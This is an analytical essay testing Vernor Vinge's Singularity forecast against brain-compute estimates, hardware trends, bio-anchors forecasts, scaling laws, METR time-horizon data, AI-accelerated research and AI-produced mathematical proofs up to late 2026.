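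| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s or equivalent | A supercomputer that passed it | A single chip that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 | Nvidia P100, 2016 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | IBM Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | IBM Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia H100, 2022 |

The comparison is rough. Moravec counted instructions, which are not quite the same as FLOPs. The supercomputers used 64-bit numbers, while the V100 and H100 reach these speeds only with less precise 16-bit numbers, though a brain's signals are noisy too. Carlsmith warned that a machine with enough FLOP/s could still lack the memory it needs or be unable to move data fast enough.

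Katja Grace tried to allow for this by measuring how fast information moves. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) uses a measure of how many connections in a network a computer can follow each second. For the brain, she multiplied the number of synapses by how often neurons fire and got between 18 trillion and 640 trillion. The best supercomputer of 2015 managed 23 trillion, so by this measure the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful. She thought such performance would cost $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, which was later than Moravec's figures implied. Copying a particular brain in detail could take far more computing than matching its abilities, and Grace cited estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that the hardware for such a copy might not be affordable until the 2040s.

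The workshop's pessimists had the highest figure, ten orders of magnitude above the largest computers of 1992, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. No conventional supercomputer has come near it, but 200,000 chips like the H100 add up to that much, and by 2026 the largest AI companies were running bigger data centres. The formula, which assumes that the buyer's budget stays the same while prices fall, gave 2042 for the same gap. The companies got there early mostly by spending many billions of dollars. Moravec understood the price of computing very well, but he didn't expect anyone to spend so much on AI before it was as capable as a person.

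### Whether the hardware curves levelled off

Vinge also described a sign that the Singularity was not coming. If neurons were as powerful as the pessimists feared, or if the philosophical arguments against thinking machines were right, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate enough of chip design. Each generation of chips has more components than the last, so engineers must hand more of the design to computers. If computers could never take over the harder parts, the designs would eventually become too complex to finish.

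Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, did level off at about that time. Intel's fastest chips went from 66 million steps per second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, then took almost two decades to reach 6 billion. But the cause was heat. Manufacturers could still shrink transistors, but they could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep the power down, so a chip with a much faster clock would have overheated. Instead, they put several processors on each chip, and later thousands of simple ones, all working at once.

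Total computing power therefore kept growing. The fastest supercomputer's speed doubled about every 12 months between 1992 and 2008, when Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and about every 17 months from then until 2022, when Frontier passed 10¹⁸. The slower pace was still about what people usually assumed in the 1990s.

Design work had not been the obstacle. Moravec reported in 1998 that computers were doing more and more of the steps in chip design, and that the time needed to produce a new generation of computers had fallen from two years to less than nine months. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for any team to arrange by hand.

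The move to parallel chips could still have hurt AI if intelligence depended on long chains of calculations, each needing the result of the one before. But a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, and a brain also gets its power from billions of slow parts working at once.

So the sign did not appear in the form Vinge described, which removes one reason for thinking that the Singularity won't happen. But this is weak evidence, because chip design turned out to need a great deal of ordinary software and many engineers, and both could have existed even if machines never matched human minds.

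### Running a mind and training one

All the estimates so far are of the computation needed to run a mind. A machine that learns also has to be trained, which takes much more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

Training a computer can be roughly compared to a person's upbringing. Thirty years is a little under a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. A computer that only matches the brain's speed would also need thirty years. It would have to be 120 times as fast to finish in three months, which requires about seven more doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. Supercomputers did take about ten years to make this gain, passing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and 120 times that speed in 2018, with IBM's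 Summit. If the participants at the 1992 workshop had allowed for training in this way, their majority's range would have been 2012 to 2042.

AI companies have since trained models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) quotes an AI-written summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, GPT-5 at about 5 × 10²⁵ and GPT-4.5 at more than 10²⁶. So the largest training runs passed 10²⁴, the estimate for a person's first thirty years, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and by 2025 they had used a hundred times as much.

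Epoch's data, which Alexander also reports, show the computing power used in training growing by a factor of 3.6 each year. If that continued after GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025, the largest runs would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, a thousand times the computation a human brain does during an upbringing.

Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4.5 surpassed humans in every intellectual dimension, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of those years. Only a much higher estimate of the brain's computing speed would change that conclusion. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, thirty years come to 10²⁶ FLOP, which GPT-4.5 exceeded. A fairer defence of the comparison is that evolution shaped children's brains over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that process a training run has to repeat.

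### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Robin Hanson had questioned the link between hardware and progress soon after Moravec published his 1998 paper. Moravec's evidence was that the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while funding shrank and the field stagnated. After that, their power doubled every year, and machines soon began to read text and recognise speech. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, then funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec maintained that computing power was the limiting factor at the time.

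Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, rejected the whole method in Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with an imaginary Moravec and other forecasters. He says the arrival date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available over time
- how fast people learn about thinking and algorithms
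- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge

A forecaster can plot the first on a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of any one is enough to ruin the forecast. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

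Yudkowsky also denies that the brain's computing power marks a threshold. Neurons are slow, mostly firing well below 200 times a second, so the brain relies on enormous numbers of them. A fast computer can imitate many slow parts by working through them one after another, but the reverse isn't always possible. The brain also uses something like half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computing. He concludes that someone who understood intelligence well could build a mind with less computing power than a brain has, while someone who understood it badly might need vastly more. If he is right, Vinge had no particular reason to expect AI soon after hardware matched the brain.

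The essay contains two historical errors, neither of which affects the argument. It gives about 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but that was his date for a supercomputer with enough power. He expected human-level AI itself about two decades later. A footnote gives 2008 as the year supercomputers reached ten trillion operations per second, which is six years too late.

Yudkowsky's main target was a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. She used Carlsmith's work and several other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, then estimated when somebody could afford it. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the dispute, gives her median date as 2052.

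By 2026 that date looked much too late, and Scott Alexander, who had written the summary, looked into why. In Alexander's view most of the method had worked. Progress since 2020 had come from more computing power, and no completely new approach had overturned the calculation. The big mistake was Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch's figure was 200%. She had expected the effective computing power behind the best AI to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, the result was 2030.

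The parity formula helps explain how a model like this can hold up despite a poor estimate of the brain's computing power. A tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by five years at one doubling every 18 months, but by only one year at growth of 10.7 times a year. An error in the growth rate moves the date much further. Alexander puts the total increase needed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch's.

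*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* takes Yudkowsky's side. Its main evidence is that developers found a new source of progress in 2024, when they began letting models do much more computing while answering a question. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. So some of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model didn't track. Alexander had considered this and thought it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

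David Schneider-Joseph made a more damaging point in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged the algorithms of 2020 to be a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other artificial devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, however good the algorithms were at the time, so they provided almost no information about how efficient the algorithms of 2020 were.

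Alexander's defence works better for forecasts made now than for Vinge's. Cotra's error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, the second item on Yudkowsky's list. Epoch could measure that rate only because companies had spent years training large models, and nobody had such data in 1993. Vinge had one good trend, a guess about the brain and an unspecified allowance for software. His window was wide enough to absorb an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate, but not to make up for not knowing how quickly software would improve.

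Vinge came close to admitting this himself in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), a talk at a conference on the Singularity. He said that combining the hardware trend with estimates of the brain's computing power gave at least half of a good reason for dating the Singularity. He called both numbers "highly dubious" and said that the lack of good ideas about the software made the uncertainty worse. Even so, he thought the 2010s would be the first decade in which, by optimistic measures, there might be enough hardware. He was too hard on the hardware trend, which has now continued for more than thirty years since his forecast. Estimates of the brain's computing power are still very uncertain, and even the range that Carlsmith found most plausible spans a factor of ten thousand.

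## The software obstacle and the future in which progress stalls

Vinge came to think that software was a bigger threat to his forecast than hardware. His doubts in 1993 had concerned the computing power of neurons and the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against thinking machines. In annotations he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that people might build computers with the raw power of a brain and still "not be able to organize the parts to behave in a superhuman way". He now considered this the strongest argument against a Singularity.

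Vinge expected engineers to attempt larger and larger programs until the programs became too complex for them to manage. A program's difficulty grows faster than its size because its parts affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a thousand parts form almost 500,000, any of which can go wrong. A faster chip runs the finished program faster, but it doesn't help the engineers keep track of the pairs.

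### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

Vinge turned this worry into a rule that he called semi-whimsical. Moore's law is the chip industry's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Murphy's law is the old joke that anything that can go wrong will. According to Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the greatest effectiveness that a software system can reach is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, by which he meant its speed, bandwidth and memory:

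E = k log H

Here E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the effectiveness of the hardware, and k is a constant. If hardware starts at H₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years H = H₀ × 2^(t/d). Putting this into the rule, with logarithms to base ten, gives:

E = k log H₀ + (0.3k/d) × t

The second term grows by the same amount every year, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in effectiveness. With a doubling every 18 months, E rises by 0.2k a year. If hardware starts at a million units, E starts at 6k. Fifteen years later the hardware is a thousand times better and E is 9k, a gain of 50%. The next thousandfold improvement raises E to 12k, a gain of only 33%.

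Under this rule, progress is slow but has no upper limit. If human ability corresponds to 15k, software in this example reaches it after 45 years. Vinge's scenario in which progress stops requires a second step, in which weak software eventually holds back hardware too.

### Three versions of the stalled future

The 1993 essay already included a version of that second step, in which engineers fail to automate chip design and hardware levels off. Vinge imagined a world with superb digital sound and pictures in which nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He compared it to the future the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969).

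Two Caltech professors, Dickerson and Delbrück, reviewed Stent's book in 1970. Stent argued that progress brings itself to an end. He thought that insecurity drives people to master their surroundings, and that children who grow up in comfort lose that drive. He also expected the sciences to reach their limits. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left, physics would become too expensive and physicists would lose sight of what they were looking for, and mathematics might become too difficult for the human brain. Most people would then live at ease, as he imagined Polynesians did.

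Max Delbrück found Stent's main points persuasive, but Richard Dickerson didn't, and he offered farming as a counterexample. When people began to grow crops around 9000 BC, they also escaped a constant struggle for food, but they used the surplus to support craftsmen, cities and writing. Dickerson added that Stent was inconsistent in declaring chemistry finished because its subject was finite and physics finished because its subject was infinite.

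In Stent's future people stop wanting progress, whereas in Vinge's they still want it but can't write the software. Dickerson's objection therefore doesn't weaken Vinge's version. Superhuman intelligence would prevent either future, and Vinge pointed out that Stent had said this about his own.

In his April 2005 talk to computing specialists, Vinge called the stalled future "Legacy Software Forever". In this future, hardware improves exponentially for a while and then levels off, either because hardware engineers run out of ideas or because programmers can't manage complexity above some limit. He listed signs to look for, including bloated software that does little more than older software, enormous failed projects, and the Counterpoint itself. Another sign was a law he credited to Steve Edelson, that the number of inventions people could make but don't increases exponentially. Physics and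 materials research would eventually suffer as well. Some programmers would be relieved to finally have time to do things properly, but most of their work would be digging through old code or reinventing it. Vinge set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* thousands of years into such a future.

Vinge gave the fullest version of this scenario in 2007 and called it the "Age of Failed Dreams". He told his audience in San Francisco that billion-dollar software projects had already failed at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control, and asked them to imagine such failures continuing. Customers would stop paying for faster chips that nobody could use, and manufacturers and research would slow down as a result. He pictured elderly nerds in care homes in 2040, asking plaintively where the Singularity was. He spent the rest of the talk on what might come after, including nuclear war, a long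 golden age, and repeated collapse and recovery.

### The symptoms of 2007

Vinge listed the symptoms of the Age of Failed Dreams in his notes for the talk, so each symptom can be checked separately.

| Symptom | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making software remains a matter of engineering | Not seen | Developers train the most capable software |
| Projects that exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Not seen | Language models use the most new hardware, and they work |
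| Some projects fail so badly that their owners can only walk away | Seen | Governments have abandoned several very expensive systems |
| Large, fully automatic systems fail spectacularly | Undecided | There have been deadly failures, but people still supervise most such systems |
| Demand for better chips falls | Not seen | AI companies have bought exponentially more computing power |
| Moore's law fails, though no physical barrier is evident | Not seen | It has slowed, but for physical reasons |
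| Research on materials for chips stagnates | Not seen | Manufacturers began printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light around 2019 |
| Storage improves longest, leaving huge databases that no software can exploit | Not seen | Language models learn from trillions of words |
| Strong AI fails to arrive, and few people are surprised | Undecided | The window is still open |

The failure of large software projects is the one symptom that has clearly appeared, but it is weak evidence because such failures were common before Vinge gave the talk. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File system in 2005 after spending about $170 million. The US Air Force cancelled a logistics system in 2012 after spending about $1 billion. Both were large record-keeping systems that needed little computing power, and failures like these would probably happen whether or not AI was advancing.

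Vinge's example of failed automation was a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Human controllers still direct air traffic, so that scenario remains untested. The nearest real case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. But both aircraft had pilots aboard, and Vinge's account requires such failures to put customers off automation in general, which these crashes did not do.

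Moore's law is the most debatable entry. Transistor counts have grown more slowly since the 2010s because very small transistors are difficult and expensive to make. Vinge described a different slowdown, in which engineers could still improve chips but had too few customers for them. In the 2020s, manufacturers have struggled to make enough chips to meet demand.

The six entries marked "not seen" amount to little more than one piece of evidence against a stall, because they are not independent. Vinge expected failed software to reduce demand for chips, and low demand to stop the improvement of chips and the research behind it. Once programmers found a use for all the hardware they could get, there was no reason to expect the later symptoms.

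### Software that people train

In 2003 Vinge named two trends to watch, progress with large software projects and the use of biological models on massively parallel computers, which might make it possible to "teach" a machine or grow it like an embryo. In his stalled future, people never master these methods.

By 2005 Vinge was more hopeful about neural networks. He noted that people had worked on them for a long time, and he thought the hardware might now be good enough. He suggested that programming could become an exercise in evolution, embryology, sociology, or "training/teaching".

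Vinge divided future software into three kinds. People would be able to prove some programs correct and plan others by ordinary engineering. He called the rest "Mongo Projects", very large systems that people badly want but can't specify, although they are sure they will recognise success. This is a good description of a language model. Nobody can write down what makes a good answer to every possible question, but a judge can usually pick the better of two answers, and developers train models on such judgments. Vinge expected this kind of software to waste far more computing power than even the most careless programmers of 2005, and he wondered whether anyone should trust it with people's lives.

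Training a neural network avoids the obstacle that worried Vinge in 2003, because nobody has to plan how the parts will affect one another. A programmer can define a network like GPT-3's in a few hundred lines of code, and the training program then sets its 175 billion parameters. Engineers still write a great deal of ordinary software to keep thousands of chips working together, but the network's ability to answer questions comes from training.

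### Scaling laws and the Counterpoint

Training has diminishing returns of its own, and researchers have measured them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT models, found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, more data and more parameters. Such a rule is called a scaling law. For computing power it has the form:

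L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L is the average prediction error and C is the computation used in training. L₀ is the error that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term aC^(−b) is the reducible error, and the exponent b determines how fast it shrinks as C grows.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore train small models to predict how well a large one will do. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict GPT-4's final error on a body of computer code. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had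 used the same computation but only a quarter as much text.

Kaplan's team measured an exponent of 0.05. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. This figure applies to the total error because they assumed a floor of zero, and the reducible error falls faster. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues collected published exponents and measured new ones on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

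| Measurement | Exponent b | Cut in error from 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 (total error, no floor) | 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as much |
| Hoffmann, 2022 (reducible error) | 0.154 | 30% | 90 times as much |
| GPT-4, 2023 (reducible error) | 0.12 | 24% | 320 times as much |
| Ferbach and colleagues, 2026 (reducible error) | 0.065 to 0.074 | 14% to 16% | 12,000 to 43,000 times as much |

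The GPT-4 exponent is an estimate, which Ferbach and colleagues made by reading the points off a chart that OpenAI had published.

The exponents differ so much partly because nobody knows the floor. From the same measurements, Ferbach and colleagues got exponents from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high they allowed the floor to be. A formula with two shrinking terms fitted better than a formula with one. The first term quickly becomes small. The second makes up most of the error and has an exponent of only about 0.03, so ten times the computation reduces that term by 7%. If that continued at larger sizes, extra computation would help much less than most published exponents suggest. But their biggest model was tiny by the standards of 2026, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law describes the range in which people measured it and isn't a universal theorem.

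Better training methods have so far reduced the computation needed to reach a given error more than they have changed how quickly error falls as computation grows. A standard method needed up to 1.4 times as much computation as Ferbach and colleagues' method to reach the same error, but the two methods had almost identical scaling exponents for large models.

Vinge's log law turns out to be nearly the same statement. Taking logarithms of the reducible error gives log(L − L₀) = log a − b log C. If we define effectiveness as minus the logarithm of the reducible error, then:

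E = b log C − log a

This is Murphy's Counterpoint with an added constant, and with training computation in place of hardware. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the same quantity as the number of nines of reliability. Going from 99% to 99.9% correct adds one nine, and so does going from 99.9% to 99.99%. The paper shows that the number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, and cites an index of general capability, built from many tests, that does the same. By these measures Vinge was right, and exponentially growing computation has produced linear gains.

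Linear gains can still carry a machine past human ability. Fogelson and colleagues note that the standard rating of chess programs also rises with the logarithm of computation, and that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. The best human player stays at about the same level, so a steadily improving program will eventually overtake that player. The Counterpoint therefore argues more against a sudden runaway than against superhuman intelligence.

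### Why tasks get longer so quickly

Other measures of AI grow exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

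Small improvements in accuracy can have large effects on the length of task a model can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of success is pⁿ. The number of steps at which that chance falls to s is:

n = ln s / ln p

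A model that is 99% accurate at each step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it can complete 693 steps at the same success rate, and with 99.99%, about 6,900. That last improvement would raise the score on a test with short questions by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

When the chance of error per step is small, the task length n, in steps, is about 0.69 divided by that chance. If the number of nines in per-step accuracy rises linearly, task length rises exponentially. Vinge's law and METR's trend can both describe the same model. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. She benefits less and less from new models, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable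 risk of failure, and he continues to benefit as new models handle longer tasks.

This compounding explains only part of the growth. Hoffmann's exponent is the most favourable in the table. If we use it and assume that the chance of a mistake at each step falls in proportion to the reducible error, tasks would become about 44% longer each year at Epoch's rate of growth in effective computing power, 10.7-fold a year. Under METR's trend, they become ten times as long each year.

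Most of the difference probably comes from what developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. The task required no other knowledge and no planning. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason in writing before it answers, could do more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Models can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which the formula assumes they never do. A scaling law for predicting text doesn't measure a model's ability to carry out many steps or correct its mistakes.

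### The case that progress will still stall

If each equal gain needs ten times the computation, developers will eventually run short of something they can't multiply by ten.

Developers may run short of text first. Hoffmann's recipe uses about 20 word fragments per parameter, so the text required grows with the square root of the computation. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size the trend implies for late 2026, needs some 58 trillion fragments. Epoch estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion fragments of usable public text. If the computation used in training runs keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the runs will need more text than that by the middle of 2029.

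Developers can get round this by reusing text, adding images and video, having models produce practice material for one another, or training more on problems whose answers a computer can check. But learning from checked answers is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new direction for research (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A shortage of text would therefore most harm the skills that are hardest to check.

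A shortage of electricity could slow this trend well before it became impossible to continue, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. About 200,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in five months, drawing roughly 0.3 gigawatts with their servers and cooling. By the end of 2030, a run on this trend would need 170 times as much computation. If chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, about the rate Epoch has measured, a five-month run would then need around 12 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Developers could ease the problem by spreading a run over several sites or letting it take longer.

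Reliability is a different sort of obstacle, because an impressive model can still make too many mistakes to work alone. By the formula above, the longest task a model completes 99% of the time is a sixty-ninth as long as the longest one it completes half the time. A model that finishes 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

Real models can do worse than the formula predicts. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes each of four repairs correctly 80% of the time. Ordinary compounding predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time. If it completed all four only 10% of the time, that figure alone would not explain the shortfall. Sinha and colleagues found one possible cause by inserting false answers into a model's record of its earlier work. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model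 made. Larger models were no better, but models that reasoned before answering did not have the problem.

If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year and the formula roughly holds, the tasks a model can do with 99% reliability lag less than two years behind those it can do half the time, which would delay progress but not stall it. The models' judgment is more worrying. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. By Vinge's definition, a lasting weakness in judgment would make his forecast fail, however good the models became at programming.

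The cost of computation is the strongest reason to expect a slowdown, because it follows from the log law. Steady gains need exponentially growing computation, which companies can afford only if their revenue grows fast enough. Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue has kept up so far.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled what would happen if spending grew more slowly. They assume that a time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use computing power. Since time horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that if computation grows half as fast, so will the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes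 month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

They checked the relationship between computation and time horizon on two families of models and found that it held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The weaker part of the argument is their assumption that experiments, rather than researchers' work, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out the possibility that AI systems could speed up the research by doing it themselves. They acknowledge the limitation, and their forecast holds only until AI systems start doing so.

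There is now some evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

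The finding is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

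Readers of the assessment drew different conclusions about what happens next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thought a naive extrapolation put AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. The researcher Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He thought a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he had seen economists make. But he had always found a later shortage more plausible, and the assessment doesn't exclude that. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't find them without more computing power, however many AI assistants they had.

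With better algorithms counted as part of H in Vinge's formula, effectiveness (E) rises linearly as long as H grows by the same percentage each year. If more effective AI raises H's percentage growth rate in proportion to E, then E grows exponentially and the Counterpoint no longer keeps progress slow. If spending falters in 2028 before AI can do enough of the research to make up for it, H and E both grow more slowly, with at most three years of Vinge's window left.

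## AI abilities in late 2026 measured against the threshold

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that no human had been able to solve, but the best public model could match a professional on fewer than half of the freelance jobs in a well-known test. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 had already met the least demanding reading of Vinge's forecast. The mathematical results matter for the stricter readings because solving such problems often requires inventing a new idea, whereas a chess program only has to choose among legal moves.

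### Three proofs

All three proofs described here have been written in Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write a mathematical argument precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, limits how much a wave can focus on average over time, however it starts. For example, a ring-shaped ripple travelling inwards piles up into a high peak at the centre, then spreads out again. A finer ripple makes a higher peak, but the peak doesn't last as long.

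Suppose the wavelength is 1/N and space has d dimensions. To measure the wave's size, average the pth power of its height and take the pth root. Apart from small corrections, the size can grow by at most these factors:

at the worst moment: N^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p))

averaged over a stretch of time: N^((d−1)(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/p)

Mathematicians proved the first limit decades ago. The second is the conjecture, for p ≥ 2d/(d−1). The extra 1/p appears because a sharp focus lasts for only about 1/N of the time.

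This conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is that a region containing a line segment in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians can break a wave into narrow beams that travel in straight lines. If beams pointing in many directions could fit into too small a region, they would overlap there for too long and exceed the second limit.

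Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

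OpenAI had already released several hundred results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns connected networks in which each point must be given one of k colours. Every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point, because the rules then determine the rest. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard when not all the rules can be obeyed. With enough colours, he proposed, telling a network where 99% of the rules can hold at once from one where at most 1% can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

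The conjecture matters because, if true, it would limit how good approximate answers can be. One classic problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz's first impressions, in Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized*, were that the paper was almost unreadable without an AI's help and that its main construction was "a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing out an answer at great length so that a few random checks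 can expose a mistake. Specialists had spent years on two others, the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz still thought a more natural proof might exist. Human researchers were also making progress, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

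The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula is off by only 38,263. Bernhard Riemann discovered that the size of such errors depends on where a certain function equals zero. The function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all its zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2, except for a set that mathematicians already understood. The hypothesis implies that the error in the prime count never grows much faster than the square root of x.

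On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half.

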